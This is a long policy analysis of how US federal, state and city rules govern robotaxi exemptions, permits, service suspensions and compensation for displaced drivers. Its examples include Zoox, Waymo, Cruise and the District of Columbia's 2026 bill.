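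On 4 August 2025 NHTSA let Zoox demonstrate its vehicles, provided it covered or removed every statement that they met all the standards, according to NHTSA's record of closing the inquiry. In the letter granting permission, NHTSA also barred Zoox from earning revenue from rides. Zoox applied for a commercial exemption later that month and got it about 11 months later. NHTSA (2026) waived parts of eight standards, including those on rear visibility, brakes and windscreen wipers, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028.

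Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the two years. That is a cap, but a loose one, since 5,000 vehicles would exceed Waymo's whole fleet in September 2026. Carrier Management (2026) lists the main conditions:

- Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road.
- It must publish maps of where its vehicles operate.
- Its remote operators must all be in the United States.
- It may not sell the vehicles to the public.

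NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. It will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which may expand as the technology matures.

These terms closely resemble those of an operating permit, and the rule on remote operators even affects who gets some of the remaining human work. The federal government can influence the pace and terms of a robotaxi service this way, but only when a vehicle does not meet federal standards. NHTSA is also rewriting the standards that assume a human driver, and expects that companies may then no longer need individual exemptions. Tesla has not applied for an exemption for its Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, and may self-certify the car, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

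The exemption also weakens the claim that a single national decision-maker would treat small firms better. Reason, a libertarian magazine, warns that NHTSA may shape its rules around the first company to win an exemption, because the agency has promised oversight that will "evolve as Zoox's technology advances". Cruise sought an exemption for its Origin shuttle and never received one, according to InsideEVs. A company turned down by one state can try another, an option it loses when the decision is national.

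### Where federal power stops

The exemption did not settle whether Zoox's software drives well. NHTSA acknowledged in its decision that no federal standard covers the performance of a system that replaces the driver, and that it could not demand a higher level of safety for an exemption. It could ask, for example, whether the vehicle stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal. In June 2026 a Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas because it could not detect heavy smoke, and the company recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles, according to Quartz (2026). The recall shows that federal officials can act after a failure, but the software did not need federal approval beforehand.

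The weakest point in the argument for judging safety once, at the federal level, is that the federal review does not yet exist. NHTSA is paying for a three-year, $5 million project to help develop the first performance standards for automated driving, and its head, Jonathan Morrison, expects to have standards by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. Until then, a state that gives up its own review would have no federal review to replace it.

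Where a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, federal law forbids states from setting a standard that differs from the federal one. Because no federal standard covers automated driving, states have room to set conditions on it. They also have their traditional powers to register vehicles, require insurance and decide who may carry passengers for money. Even with its federal exemption, Zoox needed permits from California's DMV and utilities commission before it could charge for rides there.

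### The bills in Congress

The main attempt to move this boundary is the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), which Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced on 5 February. It would require every maker of an automated driving system to prepare a safety case and give it to NHTSA on request, but the maker would not need the agency's approval before selling the system.

The bill never mentions permits, but if a manufacturer develops a safety case, it would void any state or local law that prohibits the manufacturer "in whole or in part" from making or selling an automated vehicle, or from "introducing or delivering for introduction into interstate commerce" such a vehicle. States and cities also could not require manufacturers to report serious crashes to them, although state regulators would get access to a national database. States and cities would keep their authority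 over traffic laws, registration, inspections, congestion, insurance, general consumer protection and the environment.

Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the subcommittee handling the bill, offered a replacement text dated 8 February. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) also protects state and local powers over vehicle operation that are "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of the automated system. Courts would have to decide what either text means for permits, but the wording suggests these results:

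| State or local rule | Bill as introduced | Replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a permit because the software is unsafe | At risk | At risk |
| Cap the fleet to reduce congestion | Protected | Protected |
| Cap the fleet to protect drivers' jobs | Unclear | Probably protected |
| Require a safety monitor in each car | Unclear | Unclear |
| Require reports of serious crashes | Void | Void |
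| Require insurance | Protected | Protected |

A state could argue that it may refuse any permit under either text, because the ban covers making and selling vehicles and a permit covers carrying passengers. A company would reply that refusing to let it run a robotaxi keeps the vehicle off the market "in part". If courts sided with the company, a state under the replacement text could lose the power to refuse robotaxis for safety reasons, which is the main purpose of California's DMV permit, but keep the power to limit them to protect drivers' jobs, which California has never claimed.

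The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, almost certainly in Bilirakis's subcommittee. Smart Cities Dive (2026) attributes the vote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but that committee has more than 50 members. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew as co-sponsor and voted no, although she expected the parties to agree eventually. Latta argued that the bill would fill gaps in passenger and public safety, according to *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026). The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, told the subcommittee that an earlier draft would eliminate "accountability to state and local governments". AlgeriaTech News, a secondary source, reports that the National Governors Association also objects.

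Trucks have been less divisive. On 22 May the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill with national rules for automated trucks and buses. Only the committee had passed it, despite the title of *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). The bill would require a human on board when an automated vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children, and would count time spent monitoring a truck remotely towards legal limits on driving hours. Existing federal pre-emption of state truck safety laws would also apply to automated trucks.

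Republican leaders on the Energy and Commerce Committee hoped to add the SELF DRIVE Act to the final transport package, and a Senate committee was reportedly drafting its own version. In October 2026, cities and states were still making the rules because there were no federal ones (Aued, 2026, *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot*). In mid-November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the transport bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Any bill that does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

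### Paying drivers instead of delaying robotaxis

National safety rules would not help drivers who lose work. The economists favor helping drivers directly because a ban would also give up the savings to passengers. Suppose robotaxis would save a city's passengers $40 million a year and cost its drivers $10 million in earnings. A ban would protect the drivers, but passengers would forgo the $40 million. If the city instead admitted robotaxis and raised $10 million from them for the drivers, the drivers would be no worse off and passengers would still be $30 million better off.

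**Automation taxes.** Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles asked in a 2022 paper whether governments should tax robots. In their model, robots replace workers in routine jobs and make other workers more productive. A government that could identify the routine workers would pay them directly. If it can observe only incomes, taxing high earners heavily to help low earners will lead some high earners to work less. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between the two groups, so the government needs to redistribute less through income tax.

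Guerreiro and colleagues would keep the tax only until the workers who are too old to change occupation have retired. Beraja and Zorzi's tax is also temporary, but they justify it on grounds of efficiency, not redistribution.

Uwe Thümmel reached a different answer on timing from the two papers. He found that governments should subsidise robots while they are new and expensive, and tax them once they become cheap and inequality grows, according to the summary in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026). Robotaxis are still new enough that this result might favour a subsidy for now. A general robot tax also penalises machines that help workers, and it is hard to define what counts as a robot. Robotaxis are easier to tax because officials can count the vehicles and rides, but drivers receive none of the money unless the law directs it to them.

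**Wage insurance.** This pays people who have to take a lower-paid job part of the difference:

yearly payment = share covered × (old earnings − new earnings)

The United States has tried wage insurance for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Those aged 50 or over who earned up to $50,000 in their new job could receive half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. A worker who went from $45,000 to $33,000 would have received $6,000 a year until reaching the limit during the second year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit and found that those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total.

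Wage insurance suits taxi and ride-hailing drivers less well. It pays nothing to people who can't find another job. Many drivers are self-employed, so they have no payslips to prove what they used to earn. Drivers may also lose trips to robotaxis gradually. A driver whose weekly takings fall from $1,200 to $900 hasn't lost a job, and an insurer would struggle to tell whether robotaxis, new drivers or a weak economy caused the fall.

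**Funds from automation revenue.** Syed and colleagues propose charging each firm a percentage of the value its machines add. The rate would rise with the number of workers the firm replaces and fall if it retrains staff or creates new kinds of jobs. Some of the money would reduce payroll taxes, and some would go into a public investment fund to pay for dividends to citizens, earnings insurance for displaced workers, training and public services. Their precedent for the dividends is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents each year.

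It is hard to work out how much of the value comes from the machines. A robotaxi fare pays for software, a car, a depot and people who help when the car gets stuck. Syed and colleagues suggest estimating each part's share by, for example, measuring how much output would fall without it. A company with millions of dollars at stake would dispute the estimates, and nobody has tried the scheme yet. A fund that spends only its investment returns also pays out little at first. If a city put $10 million into one and spent 4% a year, drivers and everyone else with a claim on it would share $400,000 in the first year. A charge per ride, paid straight to drivers, would avoid both problems.

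### Whether the money arrives

Supporters of permits reply that the economists' comparison assumes drivers are actually compensated. In the example, the city's passengers gain enough to compensate its drivers, but nothing forces them to. The American record gives drivers reason to doubt that they would be paid. Congress let the trade programme, including its wage insurance, lapse in July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped accepting new petitions. New York's relief for medallion owners came years after medallion prices had collapsed.

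The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would limit states' power to restrict robotaxis. It lists creating American jobs among its purposes, but none of its six sections provides money for taxi and ride-hailing drivers or others who lose their jobs. Another bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would set up grants to help truck drivers and mechanics find work and to train people to operate automated trucks.

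A permit condition can name the company that must pay, the amount and the date, and the regulator can suspend the service if the company does not pay. California put this kind of pressure on Uber's subsidiary in 2016. But regulators can impose such a condition only where the legislature allows it. It would also help only drivers in places where the company wants to operate, whereas a national programme could help drivers everywhere in the country.

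NHTSA could set one national standard for how well the software drives, while states charge a fee for each robotaxi ride and pass the money to drivers. The fee wouldn't regulate a vehicle's design or performance, so it would probably still be allowed under Bilirakis's replacement text. People who support national rules only because they want consistent safety standards would have little reason to oppose it.

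## How robotaxi permits have changed when services start, grow and stop

Congress has left robotaxi licensing to the states, whose rules differ widely. New York has no driverless service. California requires each company to go through two agencies and several rounds of testing, while Texas and Arizona mostly accept a company's own declaration that its cars are ready. Permit rules have kept some services from starting and halted others, sometimes within days of an incident. They have much less effect on how fast a service grows once it has opened.

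### The steps to a paid ride in California

Until April 2026, California did not make a company drive a set distance at one stage of testing before it moved to the next, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for state legislators. A robotaxi company now has to do the following, in this order:

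1. Test its cars with a trained person in the driver's seat for at least 50,000 miles in autonomous mode on public roads.
2. Get a second permit from the DMV and drive another 50,000 miles with the driver's seat empty.
3. Apply to the DMV for a deployment permit, with a safety case and a year's records of crashes, hard braking and cars that got stuck.
4. Apply to the CPUC for permission to charge passengers, with a plan for protecting them.

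The test miles have to cover the roads and conditions in which the company means to operate. (Trucks need ten times as many.)

A well-funded company can meet the mileage minimum fairly easily. Twenty cars that each drove 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in 25 days. Driving 100,000 miles can't show whether a car is less deadly than a human driver, which would take hundreds of millions of miles. The minimum keeps out companies that have barely driven in California, but beyond that the DMV has to rely on the safety case, which it may ask outside experts to review.

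Under its rules, the California DMV may refuse a permit only if the company has broken the state's rules or if its conduct or cars pose an unreasonable risk. The rules don't define "unreasonable risk", as the law firm Covington notes on its blog, Inside Global Tech, so officials have wide discretion over safety. A company that is refused a permit has 60 days to request a hearing before the DMV's director or a department hearing officer.

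California's deployment permit has no expiry date, so Waymo keeps its permit until the company gives it up or the DMV takes it away. Transport for London, by contrast, could make Uber justify itself each time a short licence ran out.

The California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC's) review in the fourth step is narrower, because the commission leaves road safety to the DMV. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists what a passenger safety plan must cover. For example, the company must explain how passengers will find the right car, what happens if a hostile person approaches the car, how passengers can reach a member of staff, and how all of this will work for people with disabilities.

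### New York's closed door

New York has kept robotaxis out without having to refuse anyone a permit for driverless service, because state traffic law requires anyone operating a motor vehicle to keep at least one hand on the steering mechanism while it is moving (New York State Senate, *Control of steering mechanism*). A service with nobody at the wheel is illegal until the legislature changes that law.

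Companies may test automated cars in New York City if an operator sits in each one, ready to take over. They need a permit from the state's motor vehicle department and a $5,000-a-year permit from the city's transport department, according to NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*. To use the cars as taxis, a company would also need a licence from the taxi commission. In August 2025 the city let Waymo test eight cars in Downtown Brooklyn and in Manhattan south of 112th Street.

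In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run pilot robotaxi services outside New York City with no human operator in the car, according to Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). Cities such as Buffalo and Albany would have chosen whether to take part, and each company would have paid a $1 million fee, according to Jefferson's *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (2026). Hochul withdrew the plan on 19 February, before legislators had formally considered it. A spokesperson said "the support was not there to advance this proposal", according to Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026).

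Waymo's state and city testing permits then both expired on 31 March. Waymo had reported no collisions during the tests, according to THE CITY's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026). A spokesperson for the city's transport department said that any policy on autonomous vehicles would "center workers and their well-being". But the city's programme depends on the state permit, which Waymo was hoping the state budget would revive, so the expiry should not be read as a refusal on those grounds.

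Existing law has mattered more in New York than any regulator's decision. It requires a human driver, and a bill to drop that requirement has made no progress since 2021, although Waymo had spent more than $3 million on lobbying city and state leaders by September 2025. To keep the requirement, drivers' groups only have to stop such a bill from passing. They would have a much harder task in Texas, where driverless cars are already legal.

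Waymo is still trying to bring its robotaxis to New York. In September 2026 it helped to launch A Better Road Forward, an advocacy group whose advisers include a former speaker of the city council and a former head of the state's motor vehicle department. Uber could call on thousands of New York customers to defend it in 2015, but Waymo has none there, so it has had to rely on well-known supporters instead. Two legislators have introduced a bill to ban robotaxis outright. Jefferson reports that, as of September 2026, no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state.

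New York's permit requirement does not cover supervised driving systems, though this gap has not yet taken work from drivers. In 2026 Tesla began driving its Cybercabs around Manhattan and Brooklyn with a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat. *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that the city's transport department said the cars were using a supervised system, not an autonomous one, so Tesla needed no permit. Tesla can therefore gain experience of New York's streets while Waymo, which asked for permission, cannot run its automated system there.

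### What a company needs to grow in California

A company with a deployment permit has to go back to the DMV before it makes any of seven changes:

- entering a new area
- using a new type of road
- adding a vehicle model
- changing its days or hours
- raising its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour
- dropping a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- changing the level of automation

Each application requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. If the change materially affects how the company protects passengers, the company must also send the CPUC a revised passenger safety plan.

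Once California's DMV has approved an area, a company can add robotaxis there without asking again. The DMV can order a smaller fleet only in response to a safety problem or a breach of the rules. This seriously limits the use of permits to protect drivers, because 2,000 robotaxis will take far more trips from them than 200 on the same streets. New York's medallion system, by contrast, controls the number of cabs but lets them work anywhere in the city.

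The state's control over area has had some effect on timing. The commission's August 2026 approval letter sets out the history of Waymo's applications for paid driverless service:

| Area | DMV approval | Application to the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days with the CPUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | Before the application | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
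| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

The commission approved all four. It voted on the first itself and has left expansions to its staff, who only check each new passenger safety plan against requirements the commission has already set. Opponents asked the commission to review the staff's 2024 approval, and it upheld the decision that June.

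The 2026 application took longer partly because staff asked Waymo on 1 May for more information on how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered two weeks later, and the commission approved the application three months after that. Nearly nine months passed between the DMV's approval and the commission's, including more than two before Waymo applied. Requiring a second agency's approval can therefore add months to an expansion, even when that agency agrees to it.

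### Why cities have so little say

The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which also regulates the area's taxis, tried to stop the 2026 expansion. Its board passed a resolution against Waymo's plans. In a protest to the commission, the agency warned that stalled robotaxis could block streets and trolley tracks and that the service would harm the taxi industry. It also argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether the service came. The agency's taxi committee asked for the expansion to be refused outright, citing the threat to jobs and small businesses.

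Waymo replied that the commission had already decided not to give cities a veto, which would have created a patchwork of local rules. The company had 29 letters of support from organisations including Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the California Bicycle Coalition and the National Federation of the Blind of California.

The commission's staff dismissed both protests without deciding whether they were right. A protest cannot rely on a policy objection if the application follows existing rules, so staff directed the arguments about taxis and local control to the commission's rulemaking process and those about road safety to the DMV. San Diego's concern about drivers was therefore not a factor in either agency's decision on the application. A month after the approval, the San Diego City Council unanimously asked the state for local control.

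San Francisco has complained for longer. In January 2023 the county's transportation authority asked the commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city, citing emergency calls about robotaxis that had stopped in traffic, some for hours. The commission approved the service that August. During a power cut on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. City dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the cars leave the streets. More traffic jams followed on 4 July 2026, adding to the public scrutiny that DiFeliciantonio describes.

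In 2024, in response to concerns from San Francisco's public safety officials, the state legislature required robotaxi companies to run an emergency phone line and let emergency officials close areas to their cars. Once an area is closed, a company has two minutes to direct its cars out. The state has given cities more control over robotaxis at emergencies such as fires, but it still decides whether a service may operate.

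Under Hochul's plan for New York, the state would have written the rules and each city would have chosen whether to join. That would have answered San Diego's main complaint, but it would also have let Buffalo accept robotaxis while Albany refused them, the patchwork that Waymo and the commission wanted to avoid.

### How California stops a service

Before April 2026 the DMV could punish a company only by suspending or revoking its permit, and it did so to only two companies. The first was Pony.ai, a Chinese company that had been testing driverless cars in California. In October 2021 one of its cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign after a rounding error in the software shut down the automated system. The DMV withdrew the company's permit. By late 2022 it had let Pony.ai test again, but only with safety drivers, and it later suspended that permission for a time. Pony.ai has since left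 California and now operates in China.

The second was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Days after the CPUC allowed Cruise to run a commercial service around the clock in August 2023, its cars blocked emergency crews and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire engine. Officials did not want to end the service, so they persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened.

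Cruise soon halted its driverless cars in every other state as well, and it never regained its California permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so the suspension was not the only cause. But the suspension took Cruise off the road in the city where it was best established and left Waymo without its main rival there. Using permits to slow a service is likely to have this side effect, because a company whose parent is rich and willing to wait can survive a long suspension more easily than its competitors can.

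The April 2026 rules let the DMV restrict part of a service. It can cut the fleet, the area or the hours, or require a person in the car. The freeway order of 11 November was an early use of these powers against a large operator. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, sets out the events that led to it:

- **November 2025:** Waymo opens freeway rides to the public.
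- **May 2026:** Waymo's cars drive into freeway construction zones. The DMV imposes a restriction and freeway rides stop. Waymo later recalls the software in 3,871 vehicles.
- **Late July:** Freeway rides resume.
- **5 November:** Three Waymo cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame.
- **6 November:** A Waymo car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280.
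- **11 November:** The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, for testing as well as rides.

Waymo had filed the recall with the federal vehicle regulator to correct the fault in the cars, but it did not prevent the November incidents. The DMV could then limit where the cars drove without first determining what was wrong with the software, and it took six days to do so. The public learned of the DMV's order only on 17 November, when a newspaper reported it.

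An immediate order of this kind also stays in force while the company challenges it. Waymo could ask for a hearing, which the DMV would have to hold within 21 days, but its cars would stay off the freeways until then. Uber's cars, by contrast, kept running in London throughout its appeals. California's regulator therefore has more power over a service than Transport for London had over Uber, even though both could take away a licence.

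The DMV must lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has corrected the problem, so officials could not use one to keep robotaxis off the freeways for an extra year to give drivers time to adjust.

### One state's order, a national pause

The California order applied only in that state, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo announced the pause on 17 November, according to CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026). The company said it was reviewing how its cars performed in the other markets. It continued its service on surface streets, which provides more than half a million trips a week.

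Cruise had done the same in 2023. Both companies ran much the same software everywhere, so a fault that a regulator found in San Francisco probably existed in Texas too. A company that kept operating elsewhere would also have found it hard to defend itself in court after a crash. A strict state's safety decisions can therefore limit services in states that require much less.

A restriction to protect jobs would not spread in this way. If California capped robotaxis to protect its drivers, Waymo would have a reason to send more cars to Phoenix rather than remove any.

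After Baidu's robotaxis broke down in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, the Chinese authorities stopped issuing new permits until July, even to companies that had nothing to do with the breakdown. Such a halt does not by itself take cars off the road, so it mainly slows growth. California has no equivalent power. Its DMV can restrict the company at fault, but it must still approve any other company that meets its requirements.

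### Texas and Arizona

Texas legalised driverless cars in 2017 and barred its cities from regulating them, the same year it took over the regulation of ride-hailing from Austin. For years afterwards, companies needed no special permit to run driverless cars. Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires companies to get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department to operate driverless vehicles commercially. A company must declare that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data and come to a safe stop if the system fails, and it must supply a plan for police and fire crews. The law sets no minimum mileage and does not require a safety case like California's. The department can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public.

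Arizona also relies on a company's own declarations and a plan for emergency crews. To charge passengers, a robotaxi company needs the same kind of state permit as a ride-hailing company. Cities cannot add their own rules.

Waymo began driverless rides in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio on 24 February 2026, five days after Hochul withdrew the New York plan. In California, the DMV had approved Waymo's latest expansion three months earlier, but the commission did not approve it until almost six months after the Texas launch. Even in Texas, the company started with zones of 25 to 60 square miles, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback* (2026). Texas law did not require it to start so small, but Waymo had its own reasons to expand gradually.

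States that require little at the start can still step in later. Arizona welcomed Uber's self-driving cars after California had taken them off the road. In March 2018 one of them, with a safety driver on board, struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later, and Uber closed its Arizona test programme that May. Arizona had no advance review, which might have found the weaknesses in Uber's testing.

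Cities in these states are in a weaker position. According to Jefferson, Waymo has acknowledged that its cars in Austin repeatedly failed to stop for school buses that were loading. A city with its own permit system could have kept the cars off the roads around schools at the start and end of the school day, but Austin had to rely on Waymo, the state and the federal regulator.

### What the comparison cannot settle

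The main cases compare as follows:

| Place and date | Company | Grounds | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, August 2023 | Waymo | Met the CPUC's requirements | Paid driverless rides, eight months after it applied |
| California, October 2023 | Cruise | Unsafe cars and a misleading account of a crash | Driverless service ended nationwide and never returned |
| New York State, February 2026 | Any robotaxi company | Too little support in the legislature | Driverless service remained illegal |
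| Texas, February 2026 | Waymo | State law already allowed it | Service opened in three cities on one day |
| New York City, March 2026 | Waymo | State and city permits expired | Tests of eight cars ended |
| China, spring 2026 | Companies seeking new permits | Baidu's cars stopped in Wuhan | No new permits until July |
| California, August 2026 | Waymo | Updated plan met the CPUC's requirements | Larger service area, nine months after the DMV's approval |
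| California, November 2026 | Waymo | Imminent hazard on freeways | Freeway rides stopped in California by order and elsewhere by choice |

The delay that a permit causes is harder to measure than this suggests:

delay = date the service started − date it would have started without the permit rule

Nobody can observe the second date. The table of Waymo's applications shows how long each one was with the CPUC, but some of that time may not have delayed the service, because the company could use it to hire staff or prepare depots. The table also leaves out any companies that looked at California's requirements and never applied.

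Comparing cities does not isolate the effect of permits, because companies choose where to operate. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020 and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco 34 months later, in August 2023. Its application was with the CPUC for only eight of those months, so Arizona's lighter rules may not explain the whole gap. Driving conditions may also have contributed, since Phoenix has wide, dry streets and San Francisco is hilly, dense and often foggy. Waymo kept expanding in California under the stricter system, which suggests that a large and wealthy market can outweigh a good deal of regulation.

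Apart from its law, New York is a difficult place for driverless taxis. Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner, told THE CITY that its aggressive pedestrians, large elderly population and mix of slow bicycles and fast e-bikes make it "unlike any other place in the U.S." Waymo's tests of eight cars with people at the wheel could not show when it would have been ready to remove the drivers. New York's law has kept driverless taxis off its streets so far, but whether it has delayed them by one year or several depends on how soon the cars could have coped with snow and Midtown traffic.

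Permit counts also cannot separate the effect of regulation from the effects of money and engineering. By June 2026, 36 companies had permission to test with a driver in California, down from a peak of 58. Six had received permission to test without a driver, and three to deploy without a driver, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Most of the companies that dropped out probably did so because the technology was harder or more expensive than they had expected. The 100,000-mile minimum cannot explain the decline, because California introduced it only in April 2026. Waymo already had its permit by then, so the minimum will mainly affect companies that try to follow Waymo.

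## Whether a permit can set terms for displaced workers

The permit decisions in California, New York and Texas determined when robotaxis could start and where they could drive. None required a company to do anything for drivers who lose work. The most detailed attempt to write such requirements into a permit law came in Washington, D.C., in 2026, and a council committee voted it down.

### The District of Columbia's first version

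The District is better placed to bargain than most American cities. Its council answers to no state government and can license vehicles and write labour rules in the same bill, although Congress may review what it passes. District law also prohibits commercial driverless service and allows testing only with a person ready to take over, according to the law firm Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Robotaxi companies therefore cannot charge for rides there until the council changes the law.

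Charles Allen, who chairs the transport committee of the Council of the District of Columbia, introduced the *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* with two colleagues on 1 May. In the accompanying letter, he accepted that robotaxis would compete with taxi, ride-hailing and delivery workers and might displace them. The bill responded mainly by charging operators $1 million to apply, $5 million on approval for a three-year permit, and 15 cents for every mile their cars drove. Allen meant the mileage charge to raise revenue and discourage empty driving.

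After the programme's running costs, half the money would go to public transport. The other half would pay to educate and train ride-hailing drivers who had lost work to robotaxis or were likely to. The District Department of Transportation would have 180 days to publish a report on lost jobs, with a plan for spending the drivers' share.

Each operator could run 200 cars at first. To run more, it would need the department to approve a plan for parking, empty trips and fair service across the city. The department would then set a new limit.

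The committee heard from more than 80 people and organisations over ten hours on 13 July. According to *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns* (Fischer and Reinstein, 2026), companies objected to the mileage charge, the cap and a ban on paid rides before 2028. Unions and drivers opposed the bill out of concern for safety and the jobs of the District's roughly 35,000 gig workers. Sidley had already warned that the fees might shut out all but the richest companies. By comparison, a ride-hailing firm with human drivers pays only $5,500 in application fees.

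Some opponents were open to a deal. The machinists' union opposed the bill "as written" and urged the council to amend it, citing a "lack of guardrails" for drivers and the local economy (IAM Union, 2026).

### What changed by November

Allen presented a revised version on 10 November. Rogers (2026) compared it with the first in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*.

| Clause | May | November |
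|---|---|---|
| Cars per operator | 200, which the department could raise | 200, which only a new law could raise |
| Cars citywide | No limit | 800 |
| Application fee | $1 million | $15,000 |
| Permit fee | $5 million | $750 per vehicle |
| Charge per mile | 15 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Drivers' share of the fund | Half, with no end date | A quarter, for three years |
| Collective bargaining | No provision | A right for ride-hailing drivers and for contractors who maintain robotaxis or their chargers |
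| Remote operators | No limits on their work | The taxi regulator could set ratios to vehicles, limit hours and require a driver licence |
| Late decisions by the department | A written explanation and a longer permit | The application counts as approved |

The caps would have kept the service small. Rogers estimates that charging, cleaning and repairs would keep perhaps a third of an operator's 200 cars off the road at any moment. Only the council could allow more cars, so every expansion would have given it another chance to ask for something on drivers' behalf. The companies lost the route to a larger fleet that the May version had offered. Four operators with full fleets would have used up the citywide limit, leaving no room for a fifth. Any extra profit from the shortage would have gone to those four, and a $750 fee would have recovered very little of it.

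The fee cuts answered the companies' main complaint, but much of the reduction came out of the drivers' share. If each robotaxi covers 50,000 miles a year, the November charges on 800 cars would raise about $9.7 million over three years, counting the vehicle fee once. The drivers' quarter would be $2.4 million, or about $70 for each of the District's 35,000 gig workers, before the programme's own costs. Under the May terms, a single operator with 200 cars would have paid $10.5 million over the same period, and the drivers' half would have been more than $5 million. That assumes an operator would have paid $6 million for permission to run 200 cars, which Sidley doubted.

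The training also narrowed. In May it covered education and vocational training in general, but in November the money would have gone to preparing displaced drivers for jobs in the robotaxi industry. A fleet of 800 cars needs cleaners, technicians and remote staff, but not thousands of them.

A required ratio of remote operators to cars would limit how many cars each person handles and set a minimum number of jobs. If 530 of the 800 cars were on the road day and night, one operator for every ten cars would mean 53 people on duty. Covering every hour of the week takes about 4.2 full-time workers per post, so the rule would support roughly 220 jobs. One operator for every 40 cars would support about 55. The bill left the ratio to the regulator, and Rogers's summary mentions no requirement that the jobs be in the District.

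**The right to organise.** Independent contractors generally have no right to bargain collectively under federal labour law, and Rogers reports that no other city has tried to grant them one alongside permission for robotaxis. Ride-hailing drivers, though, would be bargaining with Uber and Lyft, and Waymo would have no obligations to them. The clause is better understood as a trade between councillors, in which those who cared most about drivers would win a long-standing demand in return for admitting robotaxis. The right would also lose value as robotaxis took over more trips, because drivers would put less pressure on the companies by withholding their work. Demand for contractors who repair the robotaxis or their chargers, by contrast, would grow with the fleet.

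Allen wrote in May that the transport department had for years been supposed to create a driverless testing permit and that progress had stalled. An agency that never answers an application effectively refuses it without giving a reason. Automatic approval after a deadline would have ended this and made the council's offer more believable to companies. Drivers would have lost little, because the department had no power to bargain for them.

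Taken together, the changes gave drivers much less money but a firmer cap and more rights.

### The vote on 12 November

The committee rejected the bill two days after Allen unveiled the new version. Bash (2026), in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, reported that the vote killed it. Collins (2026), in *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*, reported that job loss and public safety dominated the debate and that the bill failed amid questions about workforce development. The fund was supposed to provide training for displaced workers, so its size probably mattered.

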